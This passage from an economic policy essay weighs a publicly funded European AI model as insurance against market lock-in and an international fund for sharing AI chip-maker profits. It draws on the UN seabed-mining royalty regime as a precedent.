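Even a rather weak public model would therefore save customers a lot if they had no alternative, but at the moment several frontier developers compete and Chinese companies give their models away. One reader objected that if competition is already lowering the price of models, Europe should support companies that use them instead of paying to compete. The plan makes more sense as insurance in case American developers ration access or one of them locks in the market. If the model costs $10 billion a year and the coalition's members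 buy 5 billion jobs, it could save them up to $170 billion in a bad year. At that maximum saving, the model would be worth paying for if the chance of such a year is above about 6 per cent.

Another reader, who had co-written an earlier proposal for a European AI laboratory, doubted any strategy that depends on open models, citing US government tests in which a leading Chinese open model had fallen further behind. Countries could also free ride by downloading the model without paying. The coalition would still need scarce chips to run it, so the plan would reduce the developers' rent but not that of Nvidia, TSMC or SK Hynix.

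The third route is an international fund, which could share AI rents with people in poor countries, as a windfall clause is meant to do. One per cent of the combined annualised operating profits of Nvidia, SK Hynix and TSMC would be about $6.7 billion, or nearly $10 for each of the world's poorest 700 million people.

The closest precedent for sharing AI rents among countries is seabed mining. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declared minerals under the open ocean the "common heritage of mankind", and an International Seabed Authority in Jamaica was to license mining and share the proceeds. The US refused to join. In 1994 other governments weakened the rules to satisfy rich countries, dropping a requirement that mining companies share their technology, but the US still did not join. By 2025 the Authority had issued about 30 exploration contracts, but no company had mined commercially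 under its rules, so it had no royalties to distribute. That April, Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under an American law instead, and a Canadian company, The Metals Company, applied within days.

The convention also covers oil and minerals that a country extracts from its own continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from shore. The country owes nothing for the first five years of production at a site, then 1 per cent of the output's value in the sixth year, rising by one percentage point a year to 7 per cent. An AI fund couldn't copy that schedule, because a model loses nearly all of its market within a year, and many chips would be near the end of their useful lives by the time the first payment was due.

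When countries negotiated over seabed minerals, nobody owned the minerals or was yet making money from them. Negotiators of an AI fund would lack both advantages. AI profits already belong to shareholders, and the governments that would have to contribute most, those of the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, can tax those profits for their own citizens.
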